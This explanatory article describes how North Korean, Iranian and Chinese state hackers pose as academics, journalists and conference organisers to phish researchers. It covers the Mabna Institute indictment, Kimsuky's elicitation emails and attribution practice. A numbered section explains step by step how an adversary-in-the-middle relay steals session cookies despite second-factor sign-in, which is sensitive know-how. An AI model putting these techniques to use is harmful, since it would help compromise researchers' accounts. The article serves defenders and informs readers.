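# How state hackers pose as academics and journalists to target researchers

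## How an impersonation attack on a researcher works

In spear-phishing, an attacker writes a message for one person or a small group, hoping to obtain a login, run malicious software (malware) or draw out information. Hackers working for the governments of North Korea, Iran, Russia and China have for years sent such messages to professors, think-tank analysts and other researchers. They pose as a colleague at another university, a reporter seeking comment, a conference organiser or a former official. This assumed identity, called a persona, may be a real person's or invented.

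The FBI's *North Korea Using Social Engineering to Enable Hacking of Think Tanks* (2023), a joint advisory by US and South Korean agencies, warned that some targets dismiss the danger because they don't consider their research or correspondence sensitive. It said that North Korea relies heavily on information it takes from policy analysts. AI policy specialists are now targets too. The security company Proofpoint reported in October 2026 that a Chinese group had approached fewer than ten people, including specialists in AI regulation and export controls. AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Proofpoint's view that the choice of targets suggested an interest in US policymaking as well as technology.

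### From public work to a first reply

The attacker begins by reading about possible targets. Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group active since at least 2012, finds its targets in open sources and then shapes a persona to appeal to them, according to the FBI advisory. Researchers publish most of the information an attacker needs. A staff page gives an email address and job title, a publication list gives the researcher's topic and co-authors, and a conference programme suggests who knows whom.

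The attacker then needs an email address for the persona. The easiest option is to open a free account in a real expert's name. Registering a web domain that resembles a newspaper's or a think tank's takes slightly more effort but looks more convincing. The expert's own mailbox is the best option, if the attacker has already broken into it. Kimsuky has used all three. It also sometimes adds a second persona to follow up on the first, which distracts the target from questioning who the first one is. The law firm Paul Hastings notes in a briefing for companies that Charming Kitten, an Iranian group with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, also stages conversations among several personas.

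Kimsuky's first email usually has no link or attachment and is meant only to get a reply. The FBI advisory lists the usual pretexts: questions about foreign policy, a survey, an interview, a document to review, a request for a résumé, or a paid commission for a paper. Researchers routinely get such requests, and software that scans mail for dangerous links finds none. The email also puts less pressure on the recipient than ordinary phishing does. In a phishing campaign that Microsoft (2026) described in May, the messages made worrying accusations and set repeated deadlines so that recipients would click before they thought. Kimsuky's operators do, however, tend to write again within two or three days if they get no reply.

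Once the target answers, the exchange may run to several emails before the attacker sends anything dangerous. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how a Chinese group sent AI policy specialists plausible invitations to contribute to policy work in July 2026, then sent a link only to those who replied. By that point the sender is familiar, and the target has more or less agreed to receive the link.

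People still seem to do most of this by hand. ESET (2026), a Slovak security company, found that espionage groups used AI to write malware and build decoy websites faster between April and September 2026. It still saw human operators running the attacks, though it could not rule out heavier automation in some operations.

### Three endings

The exchange may end in credential phishing. The attacker sends a link for the promised draft or agenda. It opens a fake Microsoft or Google sign-in page, and whatever the target types there goes to the attacker.

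The attack may instead end with a malicious file. The document comes as an attachment or through a file-sharing service, often locked with a password that the sender supplies, which helps keep antivirus software from scanning the contents. The FBI advisory warns in particular of documents that require the reader to switch on macros, small programs embedded in the file that give the attacker a way into the computer. *Inside Kimsuky's Abuse of Legitimate Remote Control Tools Across Northeast Asia*, by the South Korean company Enki White Hat, traces campaigns from the first half of 2026 in which Kimsuky sent South Korean and Japanese targets links to shared files. Opening the file started programs that copied the target's email and logged keystrokes.

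Elicitation, getting a target to give information willingly, requires no hacking. An analyst who sends a supposed journalist a page on how Washington would react to the next missile test has already handed over the intelligence. The agencies that issued the FBI advisory judge such replies "probably of high value" to the North Korean government. Because nothing on the target's computer changes, security software has nothing to detect, and the target may never find out.

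An attacker can also collect a researcher's opinions first and steal their password later. Kimsuky sometimes keeps sending thank-you notes to people after stealing their accounts.

### How a relayed sign-in gets past the second factor

Many universities and employers now require a second factor at sign-in, which is proof of identity beyond the password, such as a texted code, a prompt in a phone app or a physical key. This works well against the older kind of credential phishing, in which the attacker sets up a copy of a sign-in page that records the victim's username and password. The copy isn't connected to the real service, so no real sign-in takes place. When the attacker later tries the password on the real site, the site requires the second factor, which the attacker doesn't have. According to the security blogger Appel, a relay differs from a traditional phishing page in that it completes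 the authentication.

The relay is called adversary-in-the-middle phishing. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Defending against adversary-in-the-middle threats with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication* describes the sequence, which runs roughly as follows from the victim's side.

1. The victim follows the link to a server that the attacker controls. The server fetches the genuine sign-in page and passes it along, so the victim sees the real page, complete with the employer's logo if the real page has one.
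2. The victim types a username and password. The attacker's server keeps a copy and forwards them to the genuine site.
3. The genuine site finds the password correct and requests the second factor in the usual way.
4. The victim is in the middle of signing in and expects this, so types the code or approves the prompt. A typed code travels through the attacker's server to the genuine site.
5. The genuine site accepts the sign-in and issues a session cookie. This is a small file that the browser presents with every later request, so that the user need not sign in again on each page; NCSC New Zealand, that country's cyber security agency, compares it to a set of keys. The site sends the cookie back along the connection it came in on, which leads to the attacker.
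6. The victim lands on some ordinary-looking page and notices nothing. The attacker now holds the cookie, and with it an open session in the account.

A texted code or app prompt confirms that the account's owner is present and agrees to the sign-in, and both are true during a relay. The code is not tied to the web address where the owner typed it, so it works equally well when the attacker passes it on. Microsoft, analysing a large campaign in 2022, stressed that this is not a flaw in the second factor, since the attacker steals the result of a valid sign-in. A passkey or security key stops the relay because it responds only to the genuine site.

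According to Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, the only sign the victim can see is the wrong address in the browser's address bar. This sign is less reliable than it used to be. Mascellino reports that the Chinese group that approached the AI policy specialists used a page that drew a false browser window inside the real one, and such a window can include a false address bar.

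Changing the password afterwards may not help either. Microsoft found in 2026 that customers of one criminal phishing service could keep their access to an account after a password reset unless somebody also cancelled its active sessions. Criminals use the technique widely. The 2022 campaign, which was aimed at payment fraud, had tried to reach more than 10,000 organisations since September 2021. A relayed sign-in alone is therefore poor evidence that a government is involved.

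### What a stolen mailbox is worth

A researcher's mailbox contains unpublished drafts, travel plans, referee reports, and candid remarks from colleagues and officials who assumed only the researcher would read them. According to the FBI advisory, Kimsuky's hackers look especially for work files and contact lists, and have set accounts to forward every incoming message to an address they control without notifying the owner.

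In 2022, Microsoft watched fraudsters use stolen email sessions to try to get invoices paid. In some cases they began the fraud within five minutes of stealing the session. They came back every few hours to read new mail, replied in existing conversations, and created a rule that moved the answers out of the inbox so the owner would not see them. They then deleted their own messages. A spy with the same access could carry on a scholar's correspondence with a foreign ministry.

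A hijacked account may be more useful to the attacker for its owner's identity than for its contents. The attacker can write to the owner's contacts from the real account, with the real signature, and continue past conversations. A recipient who writes back to ask whether the message is genuine gets an answer from the attacker. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security examined over 100 adversary-in-the-middle campaigns between 2023 and early 2025 and found that 91 per cent of those it categorised came through hijacked accounts at legitimate organisations. Its sample centres on the Canadian government and critical infrastructure and does not separate spies from criminals, so the figure is better evidence of how well a trusted sender works than of any state's habits.

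According to the FBI advisory, Kimsuky uses successful break-ins to write more convincing messages to "more sensitive, higher-value targets". An attacker may therefore spend weeks corresponding with a junior analyst who has no secrets in order to reach one of the analyst's contacts.

### Names, attribution and evidence

These groups each go by several names. The FBI advisory lists Thallium, APT43, Velvet Chollima and Black Banshee as other names for Kimsuky. Charming Kitten is also called APT42, TA453, Mint Sandstorm and Educated Manticore. The form of a name often shows who coined it. For example, Proofpoint uses "TA" and a number, and Microsoft uses weather terms. In September 2022, several companies published research on Charming Kitten, each using its own name for the group, according to Axios' *Cyber firms explain their ongoing hacker group name game* (2022).

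Marketing may partly explain the separate names, but each company also sees different victims and machines. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Vendors* defended separate names for this reason. Two names may therefore overlap without covering exactly the same people. Companies also don't simply accept one another's attributions. CrowdStrike's *Naming Names* says the company must first verify them independently. For that reason its chief executive, testifying to the US Senate in 2021 about the breach of the software supplier SolarWinds, used the company's own label and did not name Russia.

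In 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike began publishing a table that matches their names for the same hacking groups. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* said the table would not become a single standard. Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* objected that the public still has no shared naming system independent of the companies. That seems a fair complaint from anyone trying to work out whether two reports describe the same group.

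Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) calls the group behind the AI policy approaches "China-aligned", and ESET uses the same kind of label for nearly all its groups. Analysts call a group state-aligned when they judge that it serves a state's interests but have no proof of who gave the orders. This caution makes sense because the hackers may not be government employees. A different Chinese group, TA415, operates as a private contractor in Chengdu, according to SecurityWeek.

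Proofpoint based its October 2026 judgement on the malware the group used, the internet infrastructure behind the attacks, and a choice of targets that fits Chinese intelligence priorities. None of these is conclusive alone, because groups share and copy malware, anyone can rent a server, and more than one government may be curious about US export controls. The case is stronger when all three support the same conclusion, but it remains an inference. Beijing has long denied conducting cyberespionage.

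Analysts show how firmly they hold such a judgement with words like "likely" or with a confidence level of low, moderate or high. In intelligence usage, the level describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning. It is not a percentage, and even high confidence is not proof. Companies have borrowed the terms without agreeing on a common scale. Microsoft gives a new cluster of activity a temporary name until it has high confidence about who is responsible.

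Most public knowledge of these attacks comes from telemetry, the data that security products send back from customers' machines and mail systems. ESET says its findings rest mostly on its own telemetry, and its public reports contain a fraction of what it sells to subscribers. Security companies see little of what happens at a university that buys none of their products, and a campaign against fewer than ten people is discovered only if those products cover at least one of them. Counts of known cases are therefore minimums, and they partly reflect where the companies have customers.

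Security companies do not always attribute similar attacks in the same way. In its report covering late 2025 and early 2026, ESET described a phishing attack on a Japanese think tank that used a fake browser window, but did not attribute it to anyone. Proofpoint later said that a Chinese group it had newly named had been phishing think tanks in Japan and the United States since at least April 2025, and described the same trick. The resemblance suggests that one group may have been responsible for both, but does not establish it.

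Governments can draw on intercepts and informants that no company has. The FBI advisory states as fact that Kimsuky is subordinate to an element of North Korea's military intelligence agency, but it does not publish the evidence, so outsiders must decide how far to trust the agencies that signed it. Indictments go further and name individuals, with dates and methods, but these are a prosecutor's allegations, and they are seldom tested in court when the accused live beyond the court's reach.

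Unlike the other sources, victims can describe what it was like to receive the message. Reuters independently found one target of the July 2026 campaign, Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He told the agency that the email had felt "slightly, nebulously off", and that he recognised the impostor after checking with others in the field. His account confirms that the approach happened and shows how it failed, but not who sent the email, and Engler would not guess at the motive. Accounts like his also come mainly from people who noticed something wrong. Attacks that end in elicitation are probably the least documented, because a researcher who answered a stranger's questions and heard no more has no reason to report it.

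## Fake professors at scale: the Mabna Institute campaign

In March 2018, US prosecutors charged nine Iranians with breaking into the accounts of almost 8,000 professors at more than 300 universities. The nine were founders, contractors and associates of the Mabna Institute, a company in Tehran. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Sealed Indictment* (2018) describes the alleged scheme from the first email to the sale of the stolen material, but the grand jury's allegations have not been tested at trial.

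Gholamreza Rafatnejad and Ehsan Mohammadi founded the institute in about 2013 to help Iranian universities and research organisations obtain foreign scientific literature. It took hacking contracts from government and private clients. According to the grand jury, it ran the university campaign for the Revolutionary Guards, and Rafatnejad had a contact there who funded part of the work. A US Treasury official, quoted in The Iran Primer's *US Sanctions Iranian Hacking Network*, said the Guards had "outsourced cyber intrusions" to the institute.

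### The email and the false sign-in page

The hackers first looked up professors' research interests and published articles online. They then emailed each one, posing as a professor at another university. The sender claimed to have read one of the target's recent articles and to be interested in several others, and included links to them.

Some of those links led to a copy of the sign-in page for the target's university, on a web domain with a name much like the university's. The professor was meant to assume that the university's system had logged them out by accident. Anyone who signed in again gave the hackers a username and password. This was the older kind of credential phishing, which didn't use a relay.

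It is normal to reach a sign-in page before a journal article, because publishers often admit readers through their university's subscription. The email was also easy to mass-produce. The hackers only had to match the article and the university to the target, and one copied page would work for every professor at the same university. The email already contained the links, so the hackers didn't have to correspond with the target first, whereas Charming Kitten's staged conversations take far more work per target.

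According to the indictment, the defendants divided the work among themselves. Seyed Ali Mirkarimi helped write and test the emails and register the lookalike domains. Mohammed Reza Sabahi drew up lists of professors and catalogued the academic databases at their universities, while others organised the stolen passwords. Mostafa Sadeghi broke into more than 1,000 accounts, about one in eight of the total, and taught Rafatnejad how to do it. Abuzar Gohari Moqadam, a real professor in Iran, allegedly exchanged stolen logins with the institute's founders.

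### How often it worked

According to the grand jury, these emails went to more than 100,000 professors' accounts, about half of them at US universities. The hackers got into 7,998 accounts. The rates below are calculated from these figures.

| | Accounts targeted | Accounts compromised | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US universities | about 50,000 | 3,768 | 7.5% |
| Universities elsewhere | about 50,000 | 4,230 | 8.5% |
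| All | more than 100,000 | 7,998 | 8% |

Overall, the hackers took over about one in twelve or thirteen of the accounts they targeted. The gap between the rates for US and other universities is probably not meaningful, because it depends on the rough figure that "about half" of the targets were in the United States. If the share had been 47 per cent, the two rates would be equal.

The 8 per cent is a rate per account over nearly five years, from 2013 to the end of 2017. Some professors may have received several emails before they typed a password, so the success rate per email may have been lower. Spam filters presumably caught some emails and some professors never opened theirs, so the rate among professors who read one was probably higher.

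The hackers could have done well with a much lower rate, because most professors' logins open the same university library and one per university was enough to get in. If each professor independently has an 8 per cent chance of giving up a password, an attacker who writes to 20 professors at one university has an 81 per cent chance of getting at least one login, and writing to 50 raises the chance to over 98 per cent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* reports 144 affected universities in the United States and 176 in other countries. That is an average of 25 stolen accounts per university. The indictment lists 21 of those countries, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and China.

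Outsiders can seldom work out a spying campaign's success rate because they rarely know both how many people the attackers wrote to and how many fell for it. The attackers are in the best position to know both numbers. A security company can count the emails its filters stop or the false pages it finds, but it usually can't see who typed a password into those pages. A university may discover which of its own accounts the attackers used without learning how many professors elsewhere received the same email.

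In this case, investigators may have seen the attackers' own records. The indictment describes lists of targets and of stolen logins, and a figure as exact as 7,998 looks like a count from such lists, though prosecutors have not publicly explained how they arrived at it. Both 7,998 and 100,000 are minimums, so the true success rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The rate is also not a reliable estimate for other groups. Kimsuky, for example, exchanges several emails with its targets and might succeed much more or much less often.

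### Stolen libraries and their buyers

The hackers copied at least 31.5 terabytes of data to servers outside the United States. Ynet's *US indicts 17 Iranians over global hacking campaign targeting universities, HBO* reports that the FBI estimated this at three times the print collection of the Library of Congress. Prosecutors list journals, theses, dissertations and electronic books among the stolen material, which came from every field, including the social sciences.

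Much of the stolen material was published work that any subscriber could read, so the campaign resembled large-scale piracy at least as much as the theft of secrets. The defendants allegedly also broke into at least 36 US companies, including three academic publishers, by trying common passwords on employees' accounts. The grand jury alleged that they copied entire mailboxes at these companies. It did not specifically allege this about the professors, but the Justice Department describes the professors' stolen accounts as email accounts, so the hackers could presumably read the emails. How much unpublished research reached the Revolutionary Guards is not public.

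The best-known figure in the case, $3.4 billion, appears in the indictment as the amount the affected US universities had spent to buy and access the material. Montenegrin police described it as damage when they handed over a suspect in 2026, according to ABC News' *Iranian national extradited to US by Montenegro over alleged $3.4B cyberattack case* (2026), but the universities still had the material after the hacks. The subscriptions that publishers failed to sell in Iran might be a better measure of loss, but even that loss could be small. Kancelaria Skarbiec, a Polish law firm, points out in *17 Iranians Indicted for $3.4 Billion Academic Hack Targeting 22 Countries* that sanctions had largely cut Iranian institutions off from the main research databases, so many of those sales could not have taken place.

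Besides supplying the Guards, the defendants sold to Iranian customers through two websites. Megapaper sold copies of stolen academic works, including to public universities. Abdollah Karima, the businessman whose company ran the site, had contracts with several of these universities. Gigapaper sold access to foreign universities' online libraries through professors' accounts, so its customers would have appeared to the library to be those professors. Such a business would benefit from having 25 accounts at one university, since the university may close any it finds.

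The mixture of customers makes the campaign hard to classify. Shmuel Gihon, a researcher at the security company Check Point, told the news site Cybersecurity Dive that the Guards were "an anchor client rather than a sole owner". This seems to fit the allegations better than the idea that intelligence officers chose each target. On that view, a professor whose work had no military value was still worth attacking, because the account gave access to a good library.

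### After the charges

On 23 March 2018, the day prosecutors announced the charges, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the institute and ten individuals. The sanctions froze any assets they had under US jurisdiction and barred Americans from doing business with them.

Very similar phishing of universities was under way again by August. The security company Secureworks found 16 domains hosting more than 300 fake sites that imitated 76 universities in 14 countries, according to Paganini's *Iran-linked Silent Librarian APT targets universities again* (2020). Schick (2018) reported that the fake pages sent victims to the university's real sign-in page. A victim could easily assume they had mistyped their password and sign in again.

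Secureworks found another worldwide wave in July and August 2019. Sophos' *COBALT DICKENS Goes Back to School Again* reported that the group showed "no signs of stopping". The group was sending emails about library services from university systems it had already broken into, with links to copies of the recipients' own library sign-in pages. The Washington Times (2019) reported that this wave involved at least 20 new web addresses and 60 universities.

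The next reported wave came at the start of the 2020 academic year. A customer alerted the security company Malwarebytes, which published its findings in ThreatDown's *Silent Librarian APT phishing attack*. Many of the false addresses it listed began with a university's real address in full, such as one belonging to Cambridge or McGill, but ended in a domain the hackers controlled. The end of a domain name determines where a link leads, so a reader who checked only the beginning would have seen nothing wrong. Threatpost reported that the hackers sent the emails in small numbers, to students as well as staff.

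By this time the hackers mostly posed as the library instead of an admiring colleague. They could send a notice about a library account without researching the recipient's publications, and students were as likely to believe it as professors. The notice also gave recipients an obvious reason to sign in.

Security companies attribute these later waves to the group that prosecutors charged. PhishLabs, which tracks phishing, had followed the group since late 2017 under the name Silent Librarian and identified it as the Mabna Institute within days of the indictment, as an extract in Malpedia's *Silent Librarian* shows. Secureworks calls it Cobalt Dickens, and Proofpoint calls it TA407. MITRE ATT&CK's *Silent Librarian* (2021), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of hacking groups and methods, also links the group's members to the institute.

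The evidence linking the later waves to the same people is good, but weaker than the evidence for the earlier campaign. The later waves used similar fake pages against similar targets, and Secureworks noted how closely the 2019 wave resembled that of 2018. However, other hackers could copy such pages, and a group may continue after some of its members leave. When prosecutors widened the case in August 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026) still dated the university campaign from 2013 to "at least December 2017". The claim that the same people went on phishing universities after the charges therefore rests mainly on the companies' judgement.

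It is harder to tell whether the charges reduced the phishing. The count of 76 universities from August 2018 isn't directly comparable with the 320 that the Justice Department announced that March, because the first covers universities that the hackers imitated in a single wave and the second covers those they broke into over nearly five years. Nobody has published figures that would allow a fair comparison. The charges and sanctions clearly did not end this type of phishing, but it is still unclear how well indictments deter hackers in general.

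The 2026 indictment names 17 people, including the original nine, and raises the number of foreign universities slightly, to 178. Prosecutors accuse three of the new defendants of attacking companies between 2018 and 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Feds charge 17 Iranians in hacking scheme that targeted healthcare* reports that one of the three allegedly attacked a COVID-19 vaccine developer in December 2020, and that the wider campaign allegedly compromised three US defence contractors and a major airline. Another was still selling stolen logins in March 2022, Kancelaria Skarbiec reports. If the allegations are true, people around the institute kept hacking after the first charges, but the allegations don't show whether the original nine did.

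Iran's mission to the United Nations had no immediate comment on the new charges, according to *DOJ unseals new charges against 17 hackers in Iran-backed campaign* (Vicens, 2026). The US government is offering up to $10 million for information on where five of the defendants are.

One of the 17, the Iranian-Turkish citizen Amir Barati, is now in US custody. Police in Montenegro arrested him in Kotor in June 2026 and announced his extradition on 1 October. Prosecutors did not charge him in 2018, but they now accuse him of drawing up target lists, writing phishing messages and tracking the progress of the campaigns. If his case goes to trial, his lawyers will be able to challenge the prosecutors' account of the campaign, possibly including the numbers behind the 8 per cent.

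## Kimsuky's fake interviews, paper requests and conference invitations

Kimsuky, the North Korean group, writes mostly to people who study North Korea and its neighbours, whereas the Mabna hackers apparently cared little about their targets' research as long as the professors' logins gave access to a good library. Kimsuky often wants its targets' opinions as much as their passwords, so its emails resemble the requests they regularly get from editors, students and colleagues.

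The FBI advisory of June 2023, which three US and three South Korean government bodies issued together, contains fourteen of these emails. For some, it also includes the follow-up message sent after the target replied. The agencies removed the names but present the emails as real. They do not say how many people received such emails or fell for them.

### Reporters, scholars and secretaries

The agencies divide the personas into journalists, academics, think-tank researchers, and a mixed group of officials, police officers and website administrators. The table summarises six of the examples.

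| Persona | Request | How the file or link arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Writer for a Korean programme | Answers to a few questions on North Korea | As a questionnaire, after the target agreed |
| Scholar at a Korean think tank | A survey on North Korea's nuclear weapons, for 300,000 won (a little over $200) | As a payment form, after the target agreed |
| Student working with a US professor | An email interview | As a link to the edited text, after the target answered |
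| Deputy director of a Korean think tank | Comments on an article | As files to review, after the target agreed |
| Senior fellow at a think tank | A 1,200-word paper for about $480 | As a review of the paper, after the target responded |
| Secretary to a member of South Korea's National Assembly | A summary of the target's remarks at a seminar | As a form for the speaking fee, in the first email |

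In five of the six, the target had already replied before anything dangerous arrived.

The offer of a fee also gives the attackers a plausible reason to send a form, since paying someone involves paperwork. The survey's organisers asked for an ID number, bank details, and copies of the target's identity card and bankbook. An impersonator could use all of these even if the malware failed.

The hackers invented the student, but the professor was a real academic at a US university. The student blamed a late reply on the professor's busy schedule, which also helped explain why the professor never wrote directly. The deputy director told the target that the files had a password because hacking was on the rise.

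The secretary thanked the target for attending a seminar held the previous day. According to the agencies, Kimsuky can learn about people's jobs and schedules from stolen emails and address books. A sender who mentions yesterday's meeting may know about it only from stolen emails.

Other Kimsuky messages are much cruder. In one, a supposed investigator told the target that someone had used their account to post an illegal video, and asked them to run a program, reply within 24 hours and then delete the email. Fake web portal administrators warned people about problems with their accounts. These messages rely on fear and haste, as ordinary phishing does, so targets can't assume that Kimsuky will always be patient and polite.

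Some of the work seems to have been routine, since the advisory shows a program for composing the emails, with boxes for the sender's name and address, the recipient, the date and a link. The security company Rapid7 says that since late 2023 Kimsuky has also forged the addresses of organisations with weak or missing DMARC settings, which tell mail servers how to handle messages with a forged sender domain.

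### A draft article from the founder of NK News

In 2023 SentinelLabs, the research arm of the US security company SentinelOne, followed one of these approaches from the first email to the fake web page. SentinelLabs worked with NK News, a subscription service that covers North Korea. The attackers posed as Chad O'Carroll, the founder of NK News, and wrote from a domain that matched the real one except for its ending.

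The first email asked the recipient to review a draft article about the North Korean nuclear threat. It contained nothing malicious and was meant to start a conversation. People who didn't answer got a reminder.

People who answered eventually received what looked like a link to a Google document. The address shown in the email belonged to a real document, an article on the nuclear threat with visible edits that made it look like a draft. But the link led to the attackers' site, which imitated the notice Google displays when a document requires permission. It showed the target's email address and a button for requesting access.

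SentinelLabs suspects that the button was there to capture the target's Google password. It couldn't confirm this because the attackers had already taken the site down.

The attackers were careful to use a real document. A suspicious scholar who copied the visible address into a browser instead of clicking on it would have found a plausible draft and might have decided that the email was genuine.

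During some of these conversations, the attackers also sent password-protected Office documents containing malware. The malware collected information about the target's computer, including its hardware and security software, which would help the attackers plan a more precise attack later.

The same group also tried to steal NK News subscriptions. In separate emails, it asked people to confirm their accounts, citing recent security updates, and led them to a copy of the NK News sign-in page. The buttons for signing up and recovering a password did nothing. The sign-in button sent the password to the attackers and then took the visitor to the real site, much as the fake university pages of 2018 had done.

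A subscription to a news service gives access to reporting and analysis, not state secrets. SentinelLabs concluded that Kimsuky wanted to know how outsiders interpret North Korea's actions. This conclusion fits the questions in the FBI advisory's examples and suggests that the group values expert opinion for its own sake.

SentinelLabs attributed the campaign to Kimsuky with high confidence. The malware and tactics matched the group's earlier work, and the fake NK News domain pointed to a server that had hosted domains already linked to Kimsuky. These matches are stronger evidence than the pretext alone, which anyone could imitate. SentinelLabs does not say how many people the group approached or how many passwords it stole.

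### Asking for opinions and nothing else

In the NK News campaign, a reply was a step towards stealing a password, but in other cases Kimsuky may want only the reply. Reuters reported in December 2022 that analysts, including Daniel DePetris, had received malware-free requests for their opinions. This is called elicitation, and several of the examples in the FBI advisory also seem to be attempts at it. In these, a supposed journalist lists three or four questions and asks for written answers within five days or by the end of the week.

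The questions closely follow the news. After the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics, one persona asked whether North Korea would resume missile tests and what Washington would do if Pyongyang offered to talk. After Russia invaded Ukraine, another asked whether the war would make North Korea less willing to give up its nuclear weapons, and whether its leaders already regarded President Biden as a lame duck.

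Two of the example emails contain the same three questions, word for word, and both refer to the missile that North Korea fired over Japan in October 2022. In one, a supposed journalist wanted quick answers, and in the other, a supposed think-tank fellow offered $480 for a paper on the same points. Kimsuky could have started a correspondence by asking about almost anything, so the repetition may mean that somebody in Pyongyang wanted those questions answered. It may also be that the writer simply reused the questions to save time.

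Technical defences are of little use against such an email. It has no link or attachment for a mail filter to inspect, and a new account in a journalist's name has no record of abuse. A second factor or security key doesn't help because the attack doesn't involve signing in. The only false thing in the message is the sender's identity, and software has few ways to check whether a particular reporter really wants an interview.

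An investigator will later find only an ordinary exchange of emails. The persona's one weakness is that it exists only in writing. The agencies say North Korean hackers avoid phone and video calls.

By writing to analysts privately, the North Korean government can get answers to its exact questions within days and ask follow-up questions. The answers may also be more candid than anything the analysts would print. Many of these analysts publish their opinions, but their articles cover subjects they chose themselves, often some time after the event. Many other governments learn what analysts think through diplomats who meet them in Washington, but North Korea has no embassy there.

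The answers may not be very useful. Most think-tank analysts have no secrets to give away, and many would tell a real journalist the same things for publication. Experts on North Korea also often disagree, so Pyongyang may receive several confident but incompatible predictions. The agencies that judged such answers valuable don't describe any decision that an answer influenced.

The value of the answers must depend partly on who gives them, since a former negotiator's guess about the US position is more useful than a commentator's. According to the agencies, Kimsuky also approaches serving officials, military personnel and people with high security clearances, as well as those who know about policy only indirectly. The method doesn't need to produce much, because an attacker needs only a free email account and a few good questions.

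### Operation GitPower and the war in Ukraine

North Korea has sent troops to fight for Russia since 2024, so Ukrainian experts may know things that the North Korean government badly wants to find out. Kimsuky has begun to write to them too, according to *Kimsuky's Operation GitPower Targeting Ukraine Behind the Front Lines of Russia's War*, which the South Korean security company Genians published in October 2026.

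In August 2026, Kimsuky posed as the organisers of a cybersecurity conference in Seoul and invited a Ukrainian security expert to speak. *North Korean hackers target Ukrainian experts for possible intelligence on Russia's war* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the email contained genuine details about the conference and offered to cover travel and accommodation. It had no malicious link or attachment, but the sender encouraged the expert to reply before receiving further materials.

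An invitation to speak gives hackers a good excuse to send files. A speaker expects a programme, a travel form and perhaps a contract, and any of these could carry malware. Since the event details were genuine, looking them up would have made the email seem more credible. To check the invitation, the expert would have had to find the organisers' contact details independently and ask whether they had sent it.

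In another case, the hackers posed as a European policy researcher who wanted feedback on a report about military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. They waited for a reply and then sent a link to a malicious archive that supposedly contained research material. Kimsuky had used almost the same sequence in the NK News campaign three years earlier, when it also asked experts to read a draft, though the subject and the targets' nationality were different.

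The hackers also disguised malware as PDFs and Zoom installers. An academic with an online meeting coming up might install Zoom without suspecting anything.

According to Genians, the attacks may have been an attempt to learn about the war, North Korea's losses, the questioning of prisoners, and talks between Ukraine and South Korea. It added that Ukraine had transferred two captured North Korean soldiers to South Korea in September, and that Pyongyang might want to know what they were saying. This is a reasonable inference from the choice of targets. Antoniuk notes that Proofpoint had reported a separate campaign in May 2025, in which a North Korean group it calls TA406 was sending malicious emails to Ukrainian government agencies, possibly to assess the risks to North Korean troops.

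The name GitPower refers to code-sharing sites such as GitHub, which the attackers used to deliver malware and communicate with infected computers. Many organisations use these sites every day, so a connection to one doesn't necessarily look suspicious. Genians regards the operation as a continuation of a Kimsuky campaign it disclosed in 2023.

Most of the attacks that Genians observed in Ukraine failed, but even a low success rate can compromise many accounts. The Mabna hackers got into almost 8,000 accounts, about 8 per cent of those they targeted. Genians could also count only the attacks it knew about, and it may have missed successful ones because people who fall for an email are less likely to report it.

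Kimsuky's approaches aren't always this elaborate. Enki White Hat obtained a Japanese email from the first half of 2026 that contained only a short request to look at some material and a link to it. The link led to an archive containing a file titled with a question about why China's leader, Xi Jinping, had gone to Pyongyang. Opening the file installed malware while displaying a real column by a professor affiliated with a Japanese think tank. Another archive contained two malicious files disguised as an invitation to a briefing session and a sheet of parking directions.

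In these emails, the hackers request nothing and build no relationship with the target. The emails are quicker to write but probably easier to detect, since they contain the link from the start. Genians also found Japanese-language documents on servers connected with GitPower, which suggests the group may have been preparing further attacks on Japanese speakers.

In January 2026 the FBI warned that Kimsuky was emailing malicious QR codes to steal passwords. Scanning a code usually opens a page on a phone, which may lack the protections of a work computer. An email filter that checks only ordinary links may also miss the code.

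### Conference papers from another North Korean group

The agencies wrote in 2023 that the themes in their advisory were specific to Kimsuky, although every North Korean hacking group uses some form of deception. That distinction is harder to maintain in more recent cases, because another North Korean espionage group, APT37, has also used conferences and interviews as pretexts to approach researchers.

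On 12 June 2026, an academic conference in Seoul discussed tourism at Wonsan-Kalma, a North Korean beach resort. Ten days later, people in research and policy received an email offering the conference materials. Malware ran in the background while the victim read them. Genians found that the attackers had built the email from public information about the event and thought APT37 was probably responsible, according to *'학술 자료집'인 줄 알았는데…북한 추정 해킹이었다* (권, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

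The attackers used a real conference and timed their message well, since organisers often circulate papers a week or two afterwards. Attendees would have been expecting the papers, and people who had missed the conference might have been glad to have them.

APT37 had tried something similar before. According to Genians, it sent a fake invitation to a national security conference in March 2025, and in another email it posed as a South Korean expert on North Korea. Cybersecurity Help's *New APT37's Artemis campaign using trojanized HWP documents* describes a separate campaign in which the group posed as Korean television writers and university professors, and held several conversations about interviews or conference appearances before sending a malicious document. This approach closely resembles the first example in the FBI advisory.

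The group also contacts targets outside email. In April 2026 UT RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas, warned in *Friend Request From Pyongyang* (2026) that APT37 was sending Facebook friend requests to researchers and academic staff as the first step towards infecting their computers. It noted that the approach exploits academics' networking habits. North Korean hackers have also posed as collaborators to approach security researchers.

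A fake interview request is therefore poor evidence of which group sent it. The security company Trellix described an attack on embassies in which a fake conference invitation coincided with real Korea–Africa forums in 2024. Trellix noted that Kimsuky had long posed as trusted institutions, but the attribution remains unsettled. Which group sent the email matters little to the recipient, but an analyst trying to identify the sender needs the malware or the servers, and an email that only asks for opinions provides neither.

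### What Kimsuky does with AI

In July 2025, Genians detected a Kimsuky attack that used AI-generated images of South Korean military identity cards. It described the attack in *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign* (2025). A year later, the company could say much more because it had spent months analysing logs from servers the group was using.

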